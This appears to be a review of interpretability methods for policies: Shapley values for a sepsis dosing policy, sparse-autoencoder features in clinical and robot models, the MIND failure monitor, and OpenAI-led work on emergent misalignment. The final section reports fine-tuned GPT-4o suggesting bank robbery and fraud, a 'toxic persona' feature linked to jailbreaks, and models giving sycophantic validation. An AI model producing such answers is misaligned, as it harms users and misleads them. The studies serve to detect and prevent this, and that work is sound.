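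After choosing the right target, an auditor must still decide how to handle unknown variables. Suppose that low pressure and high lactate always occur together. Lactate alone would then be enough to predict the policy's action, and the formula above would give each variable 25 points, even though the policy ignores lactate. Filling in unknown variables from randomly chosen patients would correctly give lactate zero, but it would also feed the policy combinations that never occur. Beechey and colleagues prefer the method that respects correlations, and they accept that the choice may depend on the user. An auditor who wants to know whether a policy uses a variable has good reason to fill in values from random patients instead, since vital signs and laboratory values in sepsis are strongly correlated.

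A hospital could not summarise a policy by averaging the Shapley values over all its patients either. Beechey and colleagues prove that when Shapley values explain actions or predictions, each variable's average value over the states the policy visits is exactly zero. In the example, low blood pressure adds 50 points to the chance of a higher dose and normal blood pressure subtracts 50. They also warn that Shapley values are easy to misread, and admit that in their own 2023 paper they swapped the contributions of two variables and then interpreted the result.

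### The cost of computing the values

ClinSDT takes 45 physiological variables as input. These can form about 35 trillion subsets, and each subset requires averaging over many patient states. Beechey and Simsek avoid this computation by training networks to estimate the Shapley values. One network predicts the policy's action probabilities when some variables are hidden. A second outputs the Shapley values of all variables at once, and a small correction makes them add up to the right total. To explain achieved outcomes, a third network estimates returns under partial information.

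They checked the method on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight variables and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, a typical error of less than 0.1. On larger versions with 24 to 36 variables, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. Nobody can calculate the exact values at that size, so these runs show that training converges but not that the results are accurate. A shortcut replaces the first network with single sampled states. On the small game, it halved the training time and matched the accuracy of a network trained on exact averages.

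The method would be harder to apply to hospital records, because it works best with data that the policy itself has generated, and a treatment policy's developers have only clinicians' decisions. Beechey and Simsek tried older data from the agent's own training, giving more weight to actions that the final policy would also choose. This reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. The correction also needs the probability with which the original decision-maker chose each action. These probabilities are recorded for a game-playing agent, but someone would have to estimate them for a doctor. Vital signs are also continuous, and Beechey and Simsek name continuous states as an open difficulty. Their main experiments use games and grids, so the method's accuracy for a sepsis policy is unknown.

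### Sparse features in clinical models

Attention and Shapley values both point to inputs, such as a lactate reading at a certain hour. A doctor would more naturally speak of "shock that needs vasopressors", which involves several measurements over several hours. Yeo and colleagues built this kind of pattern into their sparse autoencoder. Each of its 1,280 features has up to four time windows and a short list of variables, and a language model names each feature based on the patients in whom it is most active. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 names, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5.

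The time windows mainly made the features easier to interpret. Without them and the grouping of variables by organ system, the features found influential events about as well, but the share that stayed within one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Restricting each feature to a few variables mattered more to accuracy, since removing that restriction reduced the features' measured effect on predictions by 58 to 75%. The dictionary was moderately stable. When Yeo and colleagues retrained everything, matched features shared 77% of their variables. Without retraining, a dictionary from MIMIC-III kept most of its effect on newer patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor database (0.130, down from 0.149), while integrated gradients lost about half (0.045, down from 0.086).

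The features' names deserve more suspicion than the features themselves. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write explanations for individual patients, once from the named features and once from lists of important measurements. Judges preferred the feature-based explanations for their use of clinical concepts, but no longer clearly preferred them when the researchers removed the names. Yeo and colleagues caution that a language model with medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source.

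Agreement with medical opinion is a poor test for the same reason. Yeo and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked readings that count as severe on SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, above non-severe ones. On the pretrained transformer, a method called WinIT did best at 61%, against 59% for the sparse autoencoder. But replacing the events that WinIT ranked highest changed the predictions by only 0.030, less than half the 0.076 for the sparse autoencoder.

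Oded and Shahar avoid naming transcoder features by passing the features' scores back to the model's inputs. These inputs are medical terms, such as a marker for the start of a period of high glucose, instead of raw numbers. The model was trained on 39,954 admissions of patients with diabetes. Replacing the medical terms with a different way of dividing up the measurements left its accuracy about the same, so using readable terms had little effect on accuracy. However, the explanations are limited to concepts that medical experts had already defined.

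Both studies used stored records, and neither model has recommended a treatment. The models predict risks such as death or kidney injury. A feature that raises predicted risk may have no effect on a dose, just as lactate had none in the example above. Applying the approach to treatment would mean fitting a dictionary inside a policy. In ClinSDT, the obvious place is the position that holds the patient's current measurements, because the network computes its 25 dose scores from that position.

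## A robot policy monitored through named internal features

Researchers have fitted feature dictionaries to the internal activations of policies mainly in robotics, where a simulated arm can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone. These policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot arm's next movement. They do well on standard benchmarks but often fail after a small change to the camera angle or the arm's starting position.

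Ahmed and colleagues developed MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis) to detect and explain such failures. It monitors a policy's features while the robot works, raises an alarm when an attempt is going wrong, and reports which named features contributed most. MIND is a research system tested mostly in simulation.

The running example is a gripper that closes just short of a black bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or began closing too early. MIND checks two features, "gripper closing next" and "gripper near the bowl". If the first is active and the second is off, it reports an early decision to close. If the policy had misjudged the position, both features would presumably have been on.

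### Names that must hold on new episodes

The main test policy was OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that outputs each movement as a series of tokens. Ahmed and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 16,384 features to one of its middle layers. They encoded every position separately, with about 50 features active at each. They also tested LingBot-VLA and π0.5, which each have a backbone that processes the image and instruction and an action expert that generates the movements.

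The researchers fixed the list of possible names before looking at any feature. Some names describe the current state ("bowl grasped") and others a decision about the next movement ("gripper closing next"). The simulator records which are true in each frame. A feature gets a name only if it has a precision of at least 90%, a recall of at least 5% and at least 50 firings. Weak activity tends to spread over unrelated frames, so the researchers also tried counting only activity above 10, 20 or 30% of the feature's maximum. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall.

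Each name then has to pass again on held-out episodes. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names on nine tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, using 12 of the 20 starting states. They retested the names on the other eight starting states and on a tenth task. A feature's firings had to come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode.

Depending on the task group, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at the new starting states. Neurons, random directions and the dictionary of an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names. On π0.5 in simulation, the dictionary yielded 42 to 53 named concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activation coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions.

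Feature names in an action expert need more caution. π0.5 starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over ten steps, feeding each result back in. On the physical robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the action expert's activations at the last step came from copying the movement it was generating. A feature called "hand closing next" may therefore only repeat a decision already in the input. At the first step, where the input is noise, no concepts could be named using the dictionary, while four could be named using raw coordinates on each of two tasks.

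A feature needs only 5% recall to be named, so it may stay off in up to 95% of the frames where its concept is true. Several features can share a name, which helps, but finding no active grasp feature is still weaker evidence about whether the robot is grasping than finding an active one.

Ahmed and colleagues fitted a second OpenVLA dictionary from a different random start, and the two shared 81 to 83% of their named features. Only 73% of the shared features had the same name in both, so about 60% of the named features matched in both direction and name.

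### Steering with the name and against it

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the policy uses its named features by running OpenVLA on the unseen task with one feature fixed at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. They measured the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, this share rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Fixing other features, or pushing equally hard in a random direction, added at most 8 percentage points. The other two concepts were downward movements, for which the share rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%.

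These results support the names less directly than they seem to. When no feature had kept its name for a concept, the researchers steered with the closest match, provided its precision was above one half. Features with the same name can also have different effects. Steering with a single feature raised the share of one sideways movement from 8% to 99%, but steering with the sum of all features with that name raised it to only 20%. The 14 concepts did not include closing the gripper, the decision the bowl example depends on.

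On π0.5, steering moved the arm opposite to the named direction. When Ahmed and colleagues fixed a feature named "move +x" at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they fixed random features. They then computed the gradient of the action, the direction in which a small change to the activation affects the movement most. All nine named features they checked pointed slightly against the gradient, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26, where −1 means exactly opposite. Four probes trained on labelled data also pointed against it, so the reversal did not come from the sparse autoencoder.

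A feature can predict one movement and cause the opposite. Suppose the arm's velocity along $x$ is $3g-h$, and $h$ equals $g$ in every recorded episode. The velocity is then always $2h$, so $h$ is active exactly when the arm moves towards $+x$, and it would pass any naming test. But fixing $h$ at 5 when $g=1$ changes the velocity to −2, and the arm reverses. Nobody has shown that π0.5 works this way. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the inversion to how the model encodes its decisions, but they don't identify the mechanism.

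The name "move +x" is therefore still a good predictor of what the arm will do, but it misdescribes the feature's effect on the arm. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the reversal is "not an error of the name", because the name still identifies a quantity through which the policy acts. This defence is reasonable for a monitor, which only reads features, but an engineer who raised the feature to push the arm towards $+x$ would push it the other way.

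The naming rule also left the features with the strongest effect unnamed. Of the 20 features most aligned with the gradient for $+x$, 14 were labelled "move −x", with precisions of 4 to 37%, far too low for them to be named. Fixing one of them at a high value moved the arm towards $+x$ on every step, and the robot's success rate on the task fell from 100% to 0%.

### An alarm that splits into named parts

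For each named feature, MIND keeps five numbers: whether it is on now, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A logistic model gives each number a weight and adds them up to get a failure score. It learns the weights from frames of successful episodes and frames of failed episodes after things went wrong. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

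The score is linear, so the linear Shapley identity splits it exactly into one term per number, with the average successful frame as the baseline. Suppose a "bowl grasped" feature is normally on in half of the last 64 frames, has been off throughout this attempt, and has a weight of −4. The feature adds $-4\times(0-0.5)=2$ to the score. If "gripper closing next" is normally on in 10% of those frames, is now on in 60%, and has a weight of 3, it adds 1.5. MIND sums the terms for each concept and ranks the concepts. A language model then writes a short note based only on this record.

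In one real OpenVLA attempt with the bowl, the alarm was triggered 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are on in every ordinary frame but had turned off. MIND groups these features on one line, which indicates that something is unusual but gives little detail about what it is. The note also recorded a "lifted" feature as on for about twenty steps, although no grasp feature had ever come on.

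### Good detection with poor diagnosis

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation, moving objects around to cause failures. A monitor on the named features had an AUROC of 0.991, and one on the raw activations had 0.988. The named-feature monitor raised false alarms in 3% of the 88 successful episodes (about three), compared with 6% (about five) for the raw-activation monitor. It also caught 99% of failures, compared with 95%, and caught them a median of 10 steps after they began, compared with 25.

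On this evidence, restricting a monitor to named features does not make detection worse. But the 0.991 result comes from a monitor built from decision trees, and its output, unlike the linear alarm's, does not split exactly into contributions from named features.

The table shows detection and diagnosis. Diagnosis is whether the note gave the right type of failure, such as a lid never grasped or a lid not placed. The ranges are 95% intervals.

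| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, raw activations | Failure type right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 | 33% of detected failures |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) | 4 of 10 |

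In total, the notes were right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. The Spatial tasks had perfect detection and the worst diagnosis.

The two can differ this much because an alarm only has to separate success from failure. Suppose the "grasped" feature is on in 80% of recent frames in a successful attempt, in none if the robot never grasped the object, and in 10% if it dropped the object at once. An alarm that goes off below 40% catches both kinds of failure. Telling them apart depends on the difference between 0 and 10%, which a few false firings can erase. On the real stove task, where the robot had to put a lid on a pot, features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts that had never grasped it, so the notes did not reliably distinguish a lid never grasped from a lid not placed.

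The main problem is the record, not the language model that reads it. A mechanical rule that read the same record was right for 16 of the 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 4 of the 8 stove failures. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the model's answers about how the robot had moved and whether it had grasped, held and placed the object agreed with the record. The notes therefore described the features accurately but often got the failure wrong. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the record lacks concepts for the phases that separate one type of failure from another. In π0.5's action expert, those phases are not linearly present at all, so naming more features would not help there.

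The diagnosis scores also don't test the central claim. A simulator can record that the robot never grasped the bowl, but not whether the cause was a wrong estimate of the bowl's position or a decision to close the gripper too early. Researchers could test the claim by causing each fault on purpose, for instance by shifting the bowl in the camera image in some episodes and forcing an early closing command in others. MIND should then give different explanations for the two faults.

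The results on the physical robot are much weaker. For both tasks, the main monitor's interval includes 0.5. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA. The small number of attempts seems to matter less, because the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 with equally few OpenVLA episodes. Ahmed and colleagues report 0.84 for the stove, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.00. It comes from the best of several monitors they had specified in advance, so it is probably somewhat too high.

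### Are most features memorised?

MIND is partly a reply to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026). In that paper, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues concluded that most features in robot policies are memorised, meaning tied to particular episodes or scenes. The share was 99.6% in OpenVLA, 97% in a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, and 89% in one trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real-world recordings.

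Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all positions in a frame before fitting their dictionary. They sorted the features using four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature fires, how often it switches on per episode, how long it stays on, and how strongly it fires. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled features then sorted thousands of others. They admit it undercounts general features. One feature marked the robot's home position in 73% of episodes, across different scenes and tasks, but the classifier labelled it memorised because it switched on only once per episode. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four statistics and three more to compare different kinds of robot policy.

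Memorised features can still be meaningful. Swann and colleagues could interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled. Some general features also steered the robot well. For example, raising one that is active when the gripper is above an object made the arm hover there without grasping. But many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the conclusion depends on the method. They argue that averaging over positions mixes information that the policy keeps separate, and that nobody had tested the names on episodes other than those used to choose them. They show that OpenVLA has features whose names hold in new episodes and that move the arm as predicted, but not that such features are common. In each OpenVLA dictionary, the names held for between 28 and 59 features, less than 0.4% of the 16,384. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389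 OpenVLA features as general, or about 0.45%. The two counts measure different things, and a general feature could have a meaning that is not on MIND's list. Still, MIND's evidence is compatible with a dictionary in which most features are memorised.

The evidence on averaging is mixed. Swann and colleagues tried encoding positions separately and found the features less interpretable, although they still merged each camera image into one vector, which MIND does not do. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced a policy's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and let the robot continue. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of attempts when the dictionary encoded each position separately, and in 3% when it encoded their average. Another policy, X-VLA, did better with averaging (80% against 51%), and a third showed almost no difference. These results support MIND's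 choice for π0.5, but they measure how well the dictionary preserves behaviour, not how many features are general.

### Objects, places and missing information

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues raises a problem for names such as "gripper near the bowl". They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was looking at a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. In tests on a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper even if nothing was there.

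If a policy stores a movement as a path to fixed coordinates, a feature named after the bowl may track the bowl's usual position instead of the bowl itself. MIND partly guards against this on π0.5, where it moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and the feature names remained accurate on new layouts. On OpenVLA, it used the benchmark's own starting states without displacing objects further. A stricter test would move the bowl away while the gripper goes to the bowl's usual position.

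A dictionary may also lose information that the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran OpenVLA on reconstructed activations. Its success rate fell from 68% to about zero at three of the four layers tested, and to 35% at the last layer, even though the dictionaries captured 91% to 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA sorts each part of a movement into one of 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin, and the errors build up from step to step. The success rate of π0.5, which produces continuous movements, stayed above 95%.

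MIND's main OpenVLA dictionary leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and Ahmed and colleagues do not report how the policy performs on the dictionary's reconstructions. A list of active features could therefore omit something the policy depends on. These limitations don't affect the alarm, which never interferes with the policy.

Jin and colleagues chose features without naming them. They detected key moments in the arm's path, such as a grasp or a release, grouped similar moments, and looked for features whose activity changed at those times. Setting one such feature to zero lowered OpenVLA's success by 19 points on average, while zeroing random features made no difference. But zeroing a feature chosen from one task hurt other tasks about as much, with drops of 17.8 and 17.3 points. This suggests that the feature supports reaching or grasping in general, so a name taken from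 a single event would be too narrow.

Their rankings were also less stable than one might expect from MIND's 81 to 83%. At most two of the top five features matched between dictionaries with different random starts. This test is stricter than MIND's, which counted all named features, because a small change in score can push a feature out of the top five. But the top five are the relevant group for an audit that reports only a few leading features.

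### A dictionary trained on the agent's choices

All the dictionaries so far learned only to rebuild activations with few active features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July 2026, also uses the agent's actions to train its dictionary. The agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules. It sees a board of nine objects and places them one at a time into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. One of two hidden rules assigns the buckets by shape. For example, circles belong in bucket 0 under one rule and in bucket 1 under the other. The trained agent usually tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move.

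To the usual penalties on reconstruction error and activity, the researchers add

$$\alpha\lVert G(z)-\ell\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of feature strengths. $G$ is a linear function that tries to reproduce the scores $\ell$ that the agent gives to its possible actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A feature that helps predict the action is now worth keeping even if it does little for the reconstruction.

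Individual features match the agent's behaviour closely, but groups of them are less precise. One feature is active on opening moves that put circles in bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing between two rules. For each bucket, the researchers grouped the features that indicated the agent's choice of that bucket with a precision of at least 0.8. Whenever the agent chose a bucket, at least one feature in that bucket's group was active. For the shape of the chosen object, this was true of 79% of decisions. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature adds its own false positives.

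MIND's dictionary training does not use actions, so a feature that predicts the gripper closing shows something about how the policy's activations are arranged. In the game, the training rewarded features for predicting the action, which includes the chosen bucket, so finding bucket features mainly shows that the reward worked. Shape features are somewhat better evidence because the agent selects an object by its coordinates, but the choice of object still determines the shape. Training a second dictionary with $\alpha=0$ would show how many of these features appear without the reward.

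The extra term is still useful because it makes the dictionary less likely to drop details that matter for behaviour but account for little of the variance. Dropping such details may be how OpenVLA's reconstructions failed. However, the term only ensures that $G$ can predict the action from the features, so the agent might still play badly on the reconstructed activations.

The researchers did not steer or ablate any feature, so their results don't show whether the agent uses the features they found. Showing that a feature predicts the action is not enough, because even when probes were trained to predict a movement on π0.5, they pointed against the direction that caused it.

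## OpenAI's tracing of misaligned answers to internal features

A language model that answers questions is also a policy, and its answers are its actions. Developers often fine-tune such models by training them further on a smaller dataset, which can change their behaviour far outside the topic of the data. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model's first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in a model trained on insecure code and named it emergent misalignment.

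The training data contains nothing about robbing banks, so a developer who wants to know where the answer came from has to look inside the model. OpenAI researchers have published two methods for doing this. One compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and the other compares good and bad answers from a single model.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, deliberately made GPT-4o misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, such as health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and asked each copy 44 open-ended questions. A second model graded the answers for malicious intent and for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced a misaligned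 model, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

To find the internal cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, fitted to a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ranked the features by how much their average activity on the 44 questions rose after fine-tuning, then steered the original model at every token with each of the top 1,000. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ten features remained.

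Feature #10, numbered for having the tenth-largest increase in activity, was the most effective. It is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play such a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and OpenAI's summary calls it the "misaligned persona". Steering towards it made the original model answer like a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely for the one trained on insecure code but not for the one trained on bad legal information. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

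The ranking is a reason to distrust changes in activity as a guide to causes. Features #1 to #9 all rose more in activity than #10, but none is among the final ten, which include one ranked as low as 573rd.

Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens the toxic persona. Steering the model towards this persona before fine-tuning made the answers in every wrong-advice dataset more likely. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the wrong advice partly by strengthening a persona the model already represents, which also makes the persona's other behaviors more likely.

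The feature may also be useful as a warning sign. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

### Features that repair the model

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Many of the ones that could repair the model relate to answering questions or giving advice. The feature with the largest drop, #-1, is most active on the token that marks the start of an assistant's reply. Steering the misaligned models towards this feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%.

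However, pushing the original model away from these features often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective and the misaligned personas as active drivers of misalignment. This matters for diagnosis because strengthening a feature can fix a fault that the loss of that feature didn't cause. For example, a model might give bad answers because the toxic persona is active, and strengthening the assistant persona might override it.

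### Scoring features from pairs of answers

Comparing two models requires a closely related model without the fault, and the first step can discard a feature that causes the behaviour if its average activity hardly differs between the models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead select features using a single model. They choose prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimate how much each feature favours the bad answer over the good one.

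Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ (with length one), and $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $L$ be the log-loss of an answer, which is lower the more likely the model is to give that answer. Returning the feature to its average changes the activation by

$$\delta=-\bigl[(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr]\,d_i .$$

For a small change, the loss moves by about the gradient times the change, $L(a_t+\delta)-L(a_t)\approx g_t\cdot\delta$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ at $a_t$. Substituting $\delta$ gives the attribution

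$$\Delta L\approx-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

A positive value means that removing the feature would make the answer less likely, so the feature supported the answer. Measuring the change exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. The approximation takes one forward and one backward pass per answer, plus a little arithmetic for each feature.

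Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the good answer, and average the difference over many pairs. The model reads the same prompt before either answer, so the activations on the prompt are the same and only the gradients differ. Three invented features show what the score picks out.

| Feature | Distance from its average | Gradient for bad answer | Gradient for good answer | Attribution difference |
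|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Only feature A gets credit. Feature B would be excellent for steering, but it contributed nothing because it is at its usual level on this prompt. Feature C is unusually active but favours both answers equally.

The scoring formula skips the encoder and uses the activation's projection onto the feature's direction, which can be far from zero even when the feature is off. In the imaginary dosing policy, the activation $(3,1)$ has a projection of −2.6 onto the direction for "ready to come off the drug", although the encoder sets that feature to zero. The score also covers only the prompt, so it misses features that become active only while the model is writing. An auditor can use it to explain why a bad answer was likely, but not why the model gave a bad answer on one occasion and a good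 one on another.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its average. Suppose that the probability of a bad answer depends on one feature $x$ through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad L=-\ln p=\ln(1+e^{-x}).$$

The probability is 99.8% with $x=6$ and 50% with the feature at its average of zero. Setting it to zero raises the loss from 0.002 to 0.693, an increase of 0.691. But the gradient at $x=6$ is only −0.00247, so the attribution is $0.00247\times6=0.015$. The attribution greatly understates the feature's effect because the loss curve is nearly flat at $x=6$, where the method measures its slope.

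The ranking can also be wrong. On a prompt where $x=1$, the true increase is 0.380 and the attribution is 0.269. That true increase is about half the one at $x=6$, but the attribution is 18 times as high.

Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the main part of the error is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output, which measure how the curve bends. They divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example the score is about 3, so an auditor would know to distrust the attribution.

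Adding the missing term helps only a little when the change is this large. Splitting the change into smaller steps works better, and so does integrated gradients, one of the refinements Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest.

| Method | Estimated increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.691 |
| One gradient | 0.015 |
| One gradient plus the curvature term | 0.059 |
| Three steps, each with its curvature term | 0.530 |
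| Integrated gradients with six points | 0.680 |

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the simple version. Their prompts give some protection against flat regions in the output, since a model that sometimes answers well and sometimes badly is not certain of either answer. But flat regions also occur inside the network. *AtP* (2024) describes them in attention, where a weight close to zero or one barely responds to small changes, so a gradient can miss a component that matters. Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from the layers after the edited component, so checking the component alone would not reveal it.

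Evidence on how well the approximation works in practice is mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates correlated only weakly with measured effects ($R^2=0.27$) and were about twice as large. Guo and colleagues had better results with sparse autoencoder features. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases. But when they steered at five times a feature's highest recorded activity, most of the estimates were off by more than half.

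The approximation therefore seems good enough for shortlisting features. Steering can then rule out features that have no effect, but it cannot recover one that was left out because its gradient was flat.

### One feature behind two faults

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two unnamed models. The first had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from it and kept the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. To get an idea of what each feature represents, they looked at the words whose output directions lie closest to its own. For the top features, these words included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

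The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. This time there were 148 pairs.

In each case the researchers compared the 100 features they had selected by attribution with the 100 whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a separate, well-behaved one. They steered the faulty model away from each feature and the well-behaved model towards it. For emergent misalignment, GPT-5 graded the new answers. For both faults, more of the attribution-selected features could change the behaviour, in either direction, and the average change was larger.

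Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not find this surprising, because their score estimates a feature's effect on the bad answers, while a difference in activity does not. The attribution method also had more information, since it used examples of the fault itself. The comparison is still useful to a developer, who can practically steer with only a small share of two million features. Guo and colleagues similarly found that, on new prompts, ablating features chosen by attribution had larger effects than ablating features chosen by correlation.

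The same feature ranked first for both faults and was also the most effective for steering, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words closest to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the web texts that activate it most are long political arguments. Steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

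The two faults may share a cause. Alternatively, the feature could make almost any answer more extreme, so that graders looking for either fault find it more often. Steering with the feature on harmless tasks, such as writing a restaurant review, would help distinguish these explanations. If those answers also became heated, the feature would do little to explain why bad health advice spreads to other topics.

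### Changing an answer and explaining it

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not whether the feature produced the original answer. The dosing policy computes a score of $2a+b$, and steering falling pressure ($a$) up to 3 was enough to raise an ordinary patient's dose. A second patient, with $a=1$ and $b=6$, also gets a higher dose, but because of lactate ($b$). This patient's $a$ is already at its average of 1, so resetting it to the average changes nothing.

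Steering in the opposite direction also doesn't establish whether a feature caused an answer, because subtracting enough of the feature can suppress an answer it did not cause. In the second patient, subtracting 4 from $a$ lowers the score to 0 and changes the recommendation to "keep", even though falling pressure was not the reason for the higher dose.

Attribution comes closer to answering the right question, because a feature at its average level scores zero, as $a$ would in this patient. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked their shortlist by steering, which measures a different effect from the one attribution estimates. A more direct check would return each shortlisted feature to its average and measure how much less likely the original bad answer becomes. This would take about 3,500 model runs for 100 features and 35 bad answers.

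Experiments on smaller, openly available models show that steering can cause more misalignment than fine-tuning does. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the two-model comparison on four of these models. They selected 126 features by name from those whose activity had shifted most, and found that 25 could cause misalignment. Random features from the same pool almost never did. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. The feature clearly has a strong effect, but because steering produced more misalignment than fine-tuning, the result cannot show how much of the misalignment from fine-tuning the feature explains.

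Vetter and colleagues also found that a feature's rank by change in activity did not correlate with its steering effect, and that a feature's ability to cause misalignment did not predict its ability to remove it. The features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to repair the misaligned versions of those models across all the topics tested.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested more directly whether misalignment depends on the features, by preventing them from changing during fine-tuning. They selected 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, by comparing two models and then steering. They then added a penalty to the training loss,

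$$\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(z_i-z_i^{\text{base}}\bigr)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is a feature's activity in the model being trained and $z_i^{\text{base}}$ its activity in the original. This applies to features that rise with misalignment, and a mirrored term covers those that fall. Averaged over six topics, misalignment dropped by 93%, while the models still learned to give the narrow bad advice almost as well. Blocking random features, or simply those whose activity had shifted most, worked only partly or not at all.

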